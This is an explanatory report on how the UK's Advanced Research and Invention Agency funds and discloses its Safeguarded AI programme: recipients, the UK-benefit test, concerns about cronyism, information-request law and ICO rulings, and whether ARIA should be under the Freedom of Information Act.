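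ARIA still needs permission to spend outside its budget or delegated limits. Like other public bodies, it also needs approval for spending that is novel, contentious or likely to set an expensive precedent. But DSIT accepts that novel or contentious research should not count as novel or contentious spending, since funding such research is ARIA's purpose. The agreement also promises ARIA maximum autonomy over its choice of projects and its procedures.

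It is hard to say how many days this saves. Safeguarded AI opened seven funding rounds between April 2024 and May 2026. If each had needed a month for approval, the waits would have totalled seven months. But an ordinary agency would more likely have written one business case for the £59 million programme and another when the plan changed in 2025. Without the single business case, ARIA might not have been able to cancel an £18 million award and redirect the money on its own chief executive's authority. This advantage does not appear in any call's timetable because it comes before the call opens.

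Short proposals save time too. For the first phase of TA2 (machine learning), ARIA asked for four pages and gave applicants 28 days. For the second, it asked for up to 50 pages, gave them 98 days, and planned to spend longer on the decision. The second award was also far larger, so proposal length was not the only difference, but procurement law was irrelevant to both. TA1.4 applicants, however, had 79 days to write four pages, partly because the period included Christmas.

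Short proposals are also quick to review, and ARIA needs only a few reviewers. They advise a Programme Director who already knows the field and can recommend a set of projects without waiting for a committee to agree on a ranking. To attract such directors, ARIA is allowed to pay up to 24 senior staff, including programme managers, more than the Treasury's usual approval thresholds. Research councils could ask for shorter proposals, but giving one person this much influence would be a larger change for them.

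ARIA's refusal to negotiate its funding terms probably makes signing faster, but the median of 72 days suggests that it has not saved enough time to meet the six-week target. ARIA and the team still have to agree a budget and milestones, and a university may need several offices to approve terms that it cannot change.

Short proposals and director-led selection probably explain most of ARIA's speed between the deadline and the result. The single business case helps it open new calls and change plans quickly. Parliament could have given ARIA all these advantages while keeping it under procurement law, at least for grants and exempt research.

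### Who received the money

ARIA's lists for January to September 2025 and January to June 2026 include 28 new Safeguarded AI agreements, worth £23.5 million in total, all of which came from competitions. The figures include VAT where it applies, which makes companies' shares look slightly larger.

| Recipient | Agreements | Value | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 9 | £12.53m | 53% |
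| Universities | 9 | £5.63m | 24% |
| Non-profits and research organisations | 8 | £4.20m | 18% |
| Unclear legal form | 2 | £1.10m | 5% |

Universities' share is larger if the 2024 theory projects are included, but it would be only about 34% even if they had received the whole £3.5 million theory budget. Across all of ARIA's programmes in 2025–26, by contrast, universities received far more than companies. Safeguarded AI gives more to companies mainly because of the tools call, where ARIA wanted people who could build and maintain software.

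ARIA marks every company in the table as a small or medium-sized enterprise. Large technology firms could have applied, but may have had little interest in building open-source tools for a few million pounds or in applying for pilots worth about half a million. A few recipients, such as the Glasgow Lab for AI Verification, were new organisations.

The programme relies heavily on foreign organisations. At least eight of the recipients in the table are American or have a foreign legal form, such as a US limited liability company or a Dutch foundation. They received £10.1 million, or 43% of the total, whereas about a seventh of ARIA's money went abroad across all programmes in 2025–26. The two shares may not be comparable, because a foreign organisation can do its work in Britain. In the tools call, three American organisations (Obsidian Systems, Ink & Switch and the Topos Institute) received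 almost three-fifths of the money. Of the 22 theory projects ARIA lists, 13 are at UK universities and three are at foreign ones, two in Tallinn and one in Pisa.

Later increases concentrated the money further. Across all the agreements that probably belong to the programme, ARIA has promised HASH about £9.6 million (equivalent to about a sixth of the £59 million budget), the two Topos organisations about £5.5 million, Ink & Switch £4.9 million and Obsidian Systems £4.0 million. Together these awards come to about £24 million, or 41% of the budget. Two increases in the first half of 2026 raised the Topos grant for theory from £475,146 to £1.93 million.

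### The UK-benefit test

ARIA turns its legal duty to have regard to the benefit of the UK into a criterion for choosing projects. In the cybersecurity call, Ammann listed four ways a Blue Team could make a strong case.

- The applicant is in the UK and will spend most of the project's money there.
- A foreign applicant will set up in the UK and spend most of the money there during the programme.
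- A foreign applicant will do most of the work abroad but promises a direct benefit to the UK in proportion to the award.
- The project makes the rest of the programme, or a British part of it, much more likely to succeed, for example because it supplies a small but essential component that no comparable UK team can offer.

ARIA also compares a foreign proposal with the next best one from the UK. If an American company and a British one both want to verify the same kind of software, and the American team is slightly better, ARIA could reasonably choose the British team. The American company has a much stronger case if the only British applicant has never verified a large system.

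This test probably affects where teams work more than which teams ARIA funds. American organisations still won most of the tools money, and the test gives them a reason to hire in Britain or open an office there. ARIA doesn't publish how much of each project takes place in the UK, so outsiders can't calculate how many foreign winners met the usual requirement to do more than half of their work there and how many received an exception. The test may also have discouraged some foreign teams from applying.

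An ordinary public body could apply a similar test to grants and exempt research, but would have had much more difficulty applying one to the Red Team. When British public buyers award contracts covered by procurement law, trade agreements require them to treat bidders from the United States, the European Union and many other places no worse than British ones. A requirement to do most of the testing in the UK would put many of those bidders at a disadvantage, so the buyer would need a good justification, such as national security. ARIA applied its usual UK requirement to both tracks. The exclusion may therefore have narrowed the competition for the Red Team, although its supporters had presented it as a way to work with more people.

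### Whether ARIA favours people it knows

Baroness Chapman's worry about cronyism is reasonable, because ARIA asks one expert to recommend most of the winners in a field where that expert already knows many of the applicants. Directors must stay out of decisions about people with whom they have a conflict of interest, which helps, but the rule leaves a lot to judgement.

Several facts could support the suspicion. A few organisations hold a large share of the money, and some received their largest sums through increases that no other team could apply for. Some people also work on more than one project. Mirco Giacobbe of the University of Birmingham leads a theory project and, according to ARIA, is one of three researchers on a TA1.4 project about verifying AI safety while preserving privacy. Nobuko Yoshida of Oxford leads another theory project and, with Dave Parker, one of the applications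 pilots. According to University of Oxford (2025), that pilot uses the verification tool PRISM to test AI systems that analyse business processes.

A small field would produce much the same pattern even without favouritism. Few people can prove theorems about probabilistic systems, and some of them can also apply the methods to business or privacy. Birmingham and Oxford are obvious places to find them.

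The winners' names alone cannot show whether the director favoured familiar teams. Suppose 60 teams apply for theory funding and the director knows half of them. Those 30 are mostly specialists, and 15 of their proposals deserve funding. The other 30 include more people from neighbouring fields, and seven of their proposals deserve funding. A fair director would choose those 22 teams and would know 15 of them, or 68%. To detect favouritism, one would have to compare the winning and losing proposals and judge whether the director passed over better ones.

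There is also some evidence against favouritism. ARIA spread its theory money over 22 projects, more than it had planned. In the tools call, three companies that were apparently new to the programme received about 55% of the money, including the two largest awards. If davidad had wanted to reward teams he knew, he could have let the £18 million competition continue, since he had already spent hours with some of the likely finalists, but he agreed to stop it. There seems to be no public evidence that anyone at ARIA steered an award to a friend.

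This evidence is limited because a company can be new to the programme and still know its director well, and a wide spread of small grants is weak evidence of who receives the large ones. The 2026 increases deserve the most attention because ARIA did not have to compare requests such as HASH's with rival proposals. Another company might have offered to do the same work better or for less.

The procurement exclusion plays only a limited part in this. An ordinary funder could give a theory grant to a director's acquaintance without breaking procurement law, and could probably have enlarged HASH's contract if the work was exempt research. Applying procurement law to ARIA would have protected the firms that competed to be the Red Team, but would have done very little for a mathematician who lost a grant to someone the director knew. To protect that mathematician, ARIA would need to publish more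 about how it chooses teams, or let outsiders check a sample of its decisions.

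## What outsiders can find out about ARIA's awards

Outsiders can usually find out which organisations ARIA funds and how much it has promised them, but very little about why it chose them. ARIA doesn't publish reviewers' scores or explain individual decisions, and the public has no general right to ask for either. ARIA must answer requests for environmental information, and journalists and campaigners have used this requirement to get documents about its climate research, but it covers little of Safeguarded AI. Ministers say freedom-of-information requests would be too heavy a burden for a small agency, but the available figures don't support that claim.

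### What the framework agreement requires

ARIA's framework agreement with DSIT, first published in February 2023, gives ARIA four publication duties. ARIA must publish information on everyone who receives its programme funding, except where national security is at stake. It must publish its operating transactions above a threshold its board sets, and data on how its programme funding is distributed between regions. It must also comply with the Environmental Information Regulations (EIR).

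ARIA would have to comply with the EIR anyway, because they are law. The other three duties are promises between two public bodies, in a document that conveys no legal powers, so the public has no obvious way to enforce them. They are also vague. The agreement does not specify what "information" about a recipient ARIA must publish, or how soon.

The agreement has no section on procurement and does not require the annual procurement audit that ministers had listed among ARIA's safeguards. ARIA must follow the government's general rules on public money and its standard for grants, except where the government has approved adaptations.

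The National Audit Office (NAO) audits ARIA's accounts and can also investigate whether ARIA has spent its money well. ARIA must write its grants and contracts so that the NAO can see recipients' papers, as well as ARIA's own, for such an investigation. DSIT has a right of access to all of ARIA's records and staff. But the first formal review of ARIA is not due until 2032, and DSIT needs ARIA's consent to hold one earlier.

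ARIA and DSIT were supposed to review and update their framework agreement by January 2026. In June 2026, the government's page for DSIT's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency framework agreement* (2023) still listed April 2023 as the last update, and no newer version seems to be public. The 2023 text assigns the sponsor's duties to DSIT, although another department has since taken over that role.

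### What ARIA publishes about Safeguarded AI

ARIA's board set the threshold for publishing transactions at £25,000, and ARIA applies the same figure to its quarterly lists of new agreements.

| Information | What is public for Safeguarded AI |
|---|---|
| Recipients | Organisations with agreements above £25,000; the lists remove the names of individuals, although ARIA's project pages name many researchers |
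| Sums | The value of each new agreement above £25,000, and of large increases |
| Agreements | Blank templates, but apparently no signed agreement from this programme |
| Reviewers' names, scores and comments | Nothing |
| Rejected applications | Neither the applicants nor the number of applications |
| Milestone results | Nothing systematic; ARIA marks some projects as active or closed |
| Location | A regional chart for the whole agency, with no breakdown by programme |

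ARIA therefore meets most of the agreement's requirements, and its quarterly list gives more detail than the agreement requires. Each entry gives the recipient's name, the date, length and value of the award, and whether there was a competition.

By early December 2026, ARIA had named neither the teams it paid to plan the machine-learning organisation nor its cybersecurity teams. Any cybersecurity team that signed before October should appear in the list for July to September.

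Outsiders may not see smaller increases to an award, because ARIA lists changes to an agreement only if they exceed 50% of its original value. Ink & Switch's increase of £1.71 million appeared because it was 53% of the original £3.20 million. ARIA could add almost £2 million to its £4.0 million contract with Obsidian Systems without having to list the change. Entries for increases do not name the programme, so outsiders have to match them to earlier awards.

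ARIA's list of payments shows that it paid ten invoices from HASH between April and June 2026, worth about £599,000 in total, and labelled each one "Research Project". HASH has at least two agreements under Safeguarded AI, and the list does not show which agreement each invoice was for.

### Requests for environmental information

In August 2024 Lucas Amin, a journalist who writes for the newsletter Democracy for Sale, made the first serious test of the EIR at ARIA. He asked who had won grants under Scoping Our Planet, a part of ARIA's work that aims to improve climate measurement. He also asked for the value of each grant, a summary of the project and the promised outputs, as well as the total number of proposals.

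ARIA replied that what Amin had asked for was not environmental information. It maintained that view in October, but gave him some of the answers anyway, including the number of applications (140). Amin complained to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) with help from the law firm Mishcon de Reya (2025). During the investigation the ICO told ARIA that it disagreed with ARIA's view, and in February 2025 ARIA released almost everything else.

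The ICO issued its formal ruling in March. Its *Decision notice* (2025) defines information as environmental if it concerns a plan or programme that is likely to affect the environment, where "likely" means a real and significant chance, not necessarily more than 50%. The ICO reasoned that the grants would pay for research, the research would improve climate monitoring, and better monitoring would lead people to change their behaviour in ways that helped the climate. It decided that this link was enough to make the information environmental, despite the number of steps. ARIA had therefore broken the law by taking longer than 20 working days to respond.

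On a smaller point, the ICO allowed ARIA to keep technical details of two of the 11 projects blacked out, at the University of St Andrews and Cranfield University. It agreed that competitors could exploit this information and that the confidentiality clauses in ARIA's agreements protected the details. It also took into account that ARIA had released the outputs of the other nine projects in full.

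Democracy for Sale presented the case as a victory over an agency designed for secrecy. Prospect's *Uncovering the secrets of ARIA* (2025) mocked ARIA, a scientific body, for arguing that environmental information was not environmental. The ruling settled a useful point, although ARIA had not disputed that the EIR applied to it in principle.

Later requests have mostly concerned Exploring Climate Cooling, ARIA's programme on whether people could safely cool the planet. One requester received copies of the project proposals after asking ARIA to review its first answer, then complained that ARIA must have more. The ICO's *Advanced Research & Invention Agency* (2026) found in May that ARIA probably held nothing further. Nobody seems to have obtained a Safeguarded AI proposal this way.

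Even requests about ARIA's climate work have revealed little about how it chooses projects. When one requester asked about selection in spring 2026, ARIA sent the call for proposals and the programme's thesis, and said it held nothing else relevant to that part of the request, though its own process calls for written scores, reviewers' comments and a recommendation from the director. ARIA may have read the question as asking what the criteria were, not how it applied them.

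### Why the environmental rules reach so little of the AI programme

The ICO's reasoning could apply to some of Safeguarded AI's work. A pilot that used AI to balance an electricity grid might let the operator use more wind power and less gas, which would reduce emissions. That link is more direct than the one the ICO accepted for climate monitoring, so a request for the pilot's planned outputs would have a reasonable chance of success, while a request about the mathematics of probability would have almost none.

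The reviewers' scores would be difficult to obtain on request, even for the grid pilot, because of a case about UKRI. Reuben Kirkham had asked UKRI for information, including scores and feedback, from its mid-term reviews of university training centres, some of which worked on environmental problems. In April 2026 the Upper Tribunal held in *United Kingdom Research & Innovation v 1) The Information Commissioner* that the information was about UKRI's assessment of the centres and not about their research. The assessment itself did not affect the environment, so the EIR did not apply.

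This made little difference to Kirkham's right to ask, because UKRI is also subject to the Freedom of Information Act. Applying that Act, the tribunal dismissed UKRI's appeal on one of his two requests, after giving little weight to UKRI's brief opinion that disclosure would harm its work. It sent the other request back to a lower tribunal, which had used the wrong test for confidential information.

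Under the same reasoning, a requester would have no right to ARIA's scores, because the EIR do not cover scores that are not environmental information and the Freedom of Information Act does not apply to ARIA. ARIA could make this argument even about its climate programmes. A requester might reply that choosing which experiments to fund affects the environment more directly than reviewing a training centre does. No tribunal seems to have decided that point.

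### Asking a ministry or a university

ARIA's sponsoring department has to answer freedom-of-information requests about ARIA, but only with information it holds. Under the framework agreement, ARIA is not expected to supply anything for these requests, and the department is asked to consult ARIA if a disclosure would affect ARIA's work. The department could use its right of access to demand the reviewers' scores for its own purposes, and a requester could then ask the department for them. Otherwise, its files are more likely to contain budgets, forecasts and correspondence about the agency as a whole.

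This route has produced papers before. The former business department refused to release the evidence behind its decision to keep ARIA out of the Freedom of Information Act, and the ICO overruled it in its *Decision notice* (2022). openDemocracy, which had made the request, then published *Revealed* (2022), an article in which experts said the papers showed "how weak the government's case is". The department had created or collected the papers for its own use, so it could not avoid the request by pointing to ARIA.

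Universities are a better source of information about individual Safeguarded AI projects. A funded university holds its own proposal, the signed grant letter, its milestones and its correspondence with ARIA. It may also hold ARIA's red, amber or green ratings of the project. It can claim exemptions for some of this material, but ARIA cannot stop it from releasing the rest. But most of the programme's recent money has gone to other kinds of organisation, and companies such as HASH, Ink & Switch and Obsidian Systems have no duty to answer information requests.

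There seems to be no published response from a university to a freedom of information request about this programme. A few such requests could reveal more about how ARIA manages its projects than ARIA's own lists do.

### The subsidy database

ARIA is also subject to subsidy law, which normally requires British public bodies to record subsidies above £100,000 in a public database, with the recipient, amount and purpose. The database should include ARIA's larger grants to companies. But most companies in Safeguarded AI have research contracts, and a contract at a market price is not a subsidy, so the database probably adds little to ARIA's lists.

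A competitor that suspects an unlawful subsidy can also ask the funder for information to help it decide whether to bring a case in the Competition Appeal Tribunal, and the funder has 28 days to answer. A rival of HASH could have done this after the £5.69 million increase in April 2026, although ARIA might have replied that it was buying research, not giving a subsidy. There is no public sign that anyone has made such a request to ARIA.

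### Auditors, Parliament and the press

The National Audit Office (NAO) checks that ARIA's accounts are accurate and that ARIA spent its money on purposes Parliament approved. It can give a clean opinion without considering whether ARIA picked the best team. A value-for-money investigation could consider that, and would be the most powerful check on ARIA's choices because the auditors could read the scores and interview the staff. The NAO does not appear to have published one on ARIA, which is unsurprising for a young agency whose research takes years.

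Parliament can question ARIA's leaders in public. At a hearing of the Lords Science and Technology Committee in September 2026, Lord Drayson, a former science minister, asked Fisher why most of ARIA's activation partners, the organisations it pays to help turn research into companies, were American. Fisher answered that ARIA had required them to open UK operations and invest all the money in the UK, according to Times Higher Education's *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships* (2026). Such hearings can force ARIA to defend a policy, but a committee rarely has time to examine individual awards.

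Written and oral questions to ministers are an easier option. In July 2025 Lord Clement-Jones asked whether the Labour government would bring ARIA under the Freedom of Information Act, as the party had wanted in opposition. Lord Vallance, the science minister, replied that it had no plans to do so. He also told peers that ARIA had spent 300 hours on EIR requests in the previous few months, according to Hansard. The exchange was useful because ministers had not given a figure for the workload in 2021.

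Journalists and campaigners have paid much less attention to Safeguarded AI than to ARIA's climate research and its chair, Matt Clifford, who had nearly 500 outside interests in the technology sector, according to Democracy for Sale. ETC Group, which opposes geoengineering, accuses ARIA of casting aside transparency. That accusation is too strong, because ARIA publishes a lot about its spending, but it is fairer when applied to ARIA's reasons for choosing projects.

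### Finding out why ARIA rejected a proposal

Suppose ARIA rejects a small team's proposal to verify software, and the team suspects that a reviewer misunderstood it. ARIA no longer gives feedback. The Freedom of Information Act does not apply, and the Environmental Information Regulations probably don't either. The team can complain to ARIA, which promises to respond within ten working days, and then go to the Parliamentary Ombudsman through an MP.

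An applicant team's best way to see what reviewers wrote about it is probably a request under data protection law. Individuals, but not companies, can ask ARIA for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, and ARIA normally has a month to answer. Personal data can include opinions, so a lead researcher could ask to see a reviewer's comment that they had never managed programmers, though ARIA might remove the reviewer's name. If the reviewer also wrote that the team's method could not handle large programs, ARIA could argue that this comment was about the method and not about a person. The team might therefore receive the remarks about its members but not the ones that decided the outcome.

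An answer within a month would arrive before the three-month limit for seeking judicial review. Complaints to the ICO take much longer. Amin waited more than seven months from his first request to the ruling.

Other funders have to be more open than ARIA. Arts Council England warns applicants on its *Freedom of Information* page that it may have to give their applications, and its appraisals of them, to anyone who asks. UKRI's *Our publication scheme* includes a category for how UKRI makes decisions.

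### Tracing the £18 million

In the interview that announced the cancellation of TA2 (machine learning), ARIA did not break down where the money would go, so outsiders have to work it out from the lists of increases. The five large increases already described and two smaller ones for the Topos organisations, from January and May 2026, total £13.32 million.

Even this total may be too high or too low. Some of the increases may have come from other parts of the programme's budget. University College London, for instance, received another £1.17 million in May, and the list doesn't show which programme paid for it. ARIA may also have made increases too small to list. Entries for new agreements do name the programme, but they don't show whether the money came from the £18 million.

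A later plan makes the budget even harder to follow. In mid-2026 ARIA expected to open a £10 million rolling call for Safeguarded AI and Scaling Trust together, with agreements of up to four years, but it did not publish each programme's share. A four-year agreement would also run well past the end of 2027, when Safeguarded AI is due to finish.

ARIA could answer the question with a table of a dozen rows. An MP could ask the minister for that table, and the NAO could trace the payments through ARIA's accounts, but there is no sign that anyone has done either. An ordinary research funder might not have published the table, but a journalist could have requested it from them. It would be hard to argue that the totals were commercially sensitive, since ARIA already publishes the value of most agreements.

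### Finding out whether a director had ties to a recipient

ARIA publishes a register of interests for its board, committee members and Programme Directors, and updates it every quarter. The register lists public appointments, directorships, business interests and affiliations. According to ARIA's *Reporting and policies* page in April 2025, staff also disclose personal shareholdings, recently expired interests and the interests of people connected to them, but ARIA does not publish those.

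ARIA's public register might not show that a director owned shares in an applicant, had advised it until the previous year or was married to one of its managers. ARIA should know about these interests, and they are among those an outsider would most want to see. There are reasons to keep some of the details private, especially those about relatives who never chose a public role. ARIA could still disclose, without giving the reason, that a director had stayed out of a decision, but it does not seem to do so.

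The categories also left out Technical Specialists, who evaluate research and run projects from day to day, so a register based on job titles can miss people with real influence over awards. Ammann was a Technical Specialist before she became Programme Director, though there is no suggestion that she had a conflict.

Outsiders can find some ties without ARIA's help. The UK company register shows who runs and controls a company. Scientific papers list their authors, so someone could check whether davidad had written papers with any of the 22 theory teams. If he had, only ARIA could say whether another director evaluated that team's proposal.

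### What ARIA volunteers

ARIA publishes a lot of information that neither the law nor the framework agreement requires. It puts its calls, selection criteria and programme theses online and keeps old calls available. It also publishes its standard agreements, so applicants can read them before they apply. Every quarter it publishes its staff numbers, the purchases and funding calls it expects to make over the next three months, and how quickly it pays invoices. In April to June 2026 it paid 97.9% of invoices within 30 days.

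In 2025 ARIA advertised for an IT supplier on the government's tender website, though it was not required to. It published the main tender document and gave further details to bidders who signed a non-disclosure agreement.

ARIA is most open about decisions on climate experiments. An independent committee advises on them, and ARIA (2025) published a letter in which its chief executive approved the funding for a set of outdoor experiments and gave his conditions. Nothing comparable exists for Safeguarded AI awards. ARIA has good reason to explain outdoor experiments more fully, because they affect people who live nearby, but the letter shows that it can explain a sensitive funding decision in public.

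ARIA also posts all its EIR responses, so others can read what one requester obtained. Such publication is valuable, but ARIA chooses what to include and can stop, as it did with feedback to rejected applicants.

### The burden of answering requests

In July 2025 Vallance argued that ARIA is a small body that should spend its time on research, and that information requests can be a very large burden. Another peer worried that someone could use AI to generate 100,000 questions in half an hour.

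ARIA has received a modest number of requests so far. It numbers its EIR responses, and it sent number 20 around February 2026 and had number 27 on its website by May, which suggests about two a month. In 2021, MPs discussed figures of about 300 freedom-of-information requests a year for UKRI and 48 for DARPA.

However, each request seems to take ARIA a long time. If ARIA numbers requests in order, it had received fewer than 20 by July 2025, so the 300 hours average more than 15 per request. Some of that time probably went on disputes such as Amin's, which ARIA could have shortened by accepting earlier that climate monitoring is environmental.

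As a rough upper estimate, answering requests under the Freedom of Information Act would take ARIA 4,500 hours a year, assuming it received 300 requests, as many as UKRI, and each took 15 hours. That is the work of nearly three full-time staff in an agency of about 90 people. One person could handle 100 requests a year. Three extra staff would be a noticeable expense, but ARIA could afford them, given that it signed a 13-month contract with a communications firm for £911,250 in June 2026.

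The Act's cost limit would also protect ARIA from very large requests better than the current rules do. The EIR have no such limit, so ARIA has to argue that a request is manifestly unreasonable. It warned one requester that it would do this unless they narrowed their request by 6 March 2026. The Act also lets public bodies refuse vexatious requests, which should cover most of the 100,000 questions. AI could still increase the number of legitimate requests, and the figures for UKRI and DARPA may now be too low.

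### The effect on risky research

Vallance also argued that countries which tried to copy ARPA failed because they controlled their agencies too tightly. But DARPA has to answer information requests. Vallance replied that DARPA is much larger than ARIA, which is relevant to the workload of answering requests but not to whether scrutiny makes people cautious.

ARIA's climate work offers some evidence on whether exposure to information requests makes the agency more cautious. This work is probably the most controversial research ARIA funds and is the most exposed to such requests, yet ARIA has continued to fund it and has approved outdoor experiments. When ARIA told the ICO that researchers needed a safe space to plan at an early stage, the ICO let it withhold the sensitive technical details but required it to release the rest. Critics of the exclusion want something close to this for the whole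 agency.

The comparison has limits. Nobody knows which climate researchers decided not to apply, or how many applicants realised that the EIR covered their proposals. Reviewers might also be less frank if they expected applicants to read their comments, and ARIA relies on frank advice more than a funder that follows a panel's ranking does. But ARIA could release the substance of the comments without reviewers' names.

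The critics have the better case on workload, and probably on risk. Jon Baines, one of Amin's lawyers, thinks Parliament was wrong to exclude ARIA from the Act. He is probably right, given that ARIA now has more than £500 million of research agreements in force. ARIA has also already had to build a system for environmental requests, which weakens the strongest remaining argument for the exclusion, that a young agency would have to set up a new system while it grows.
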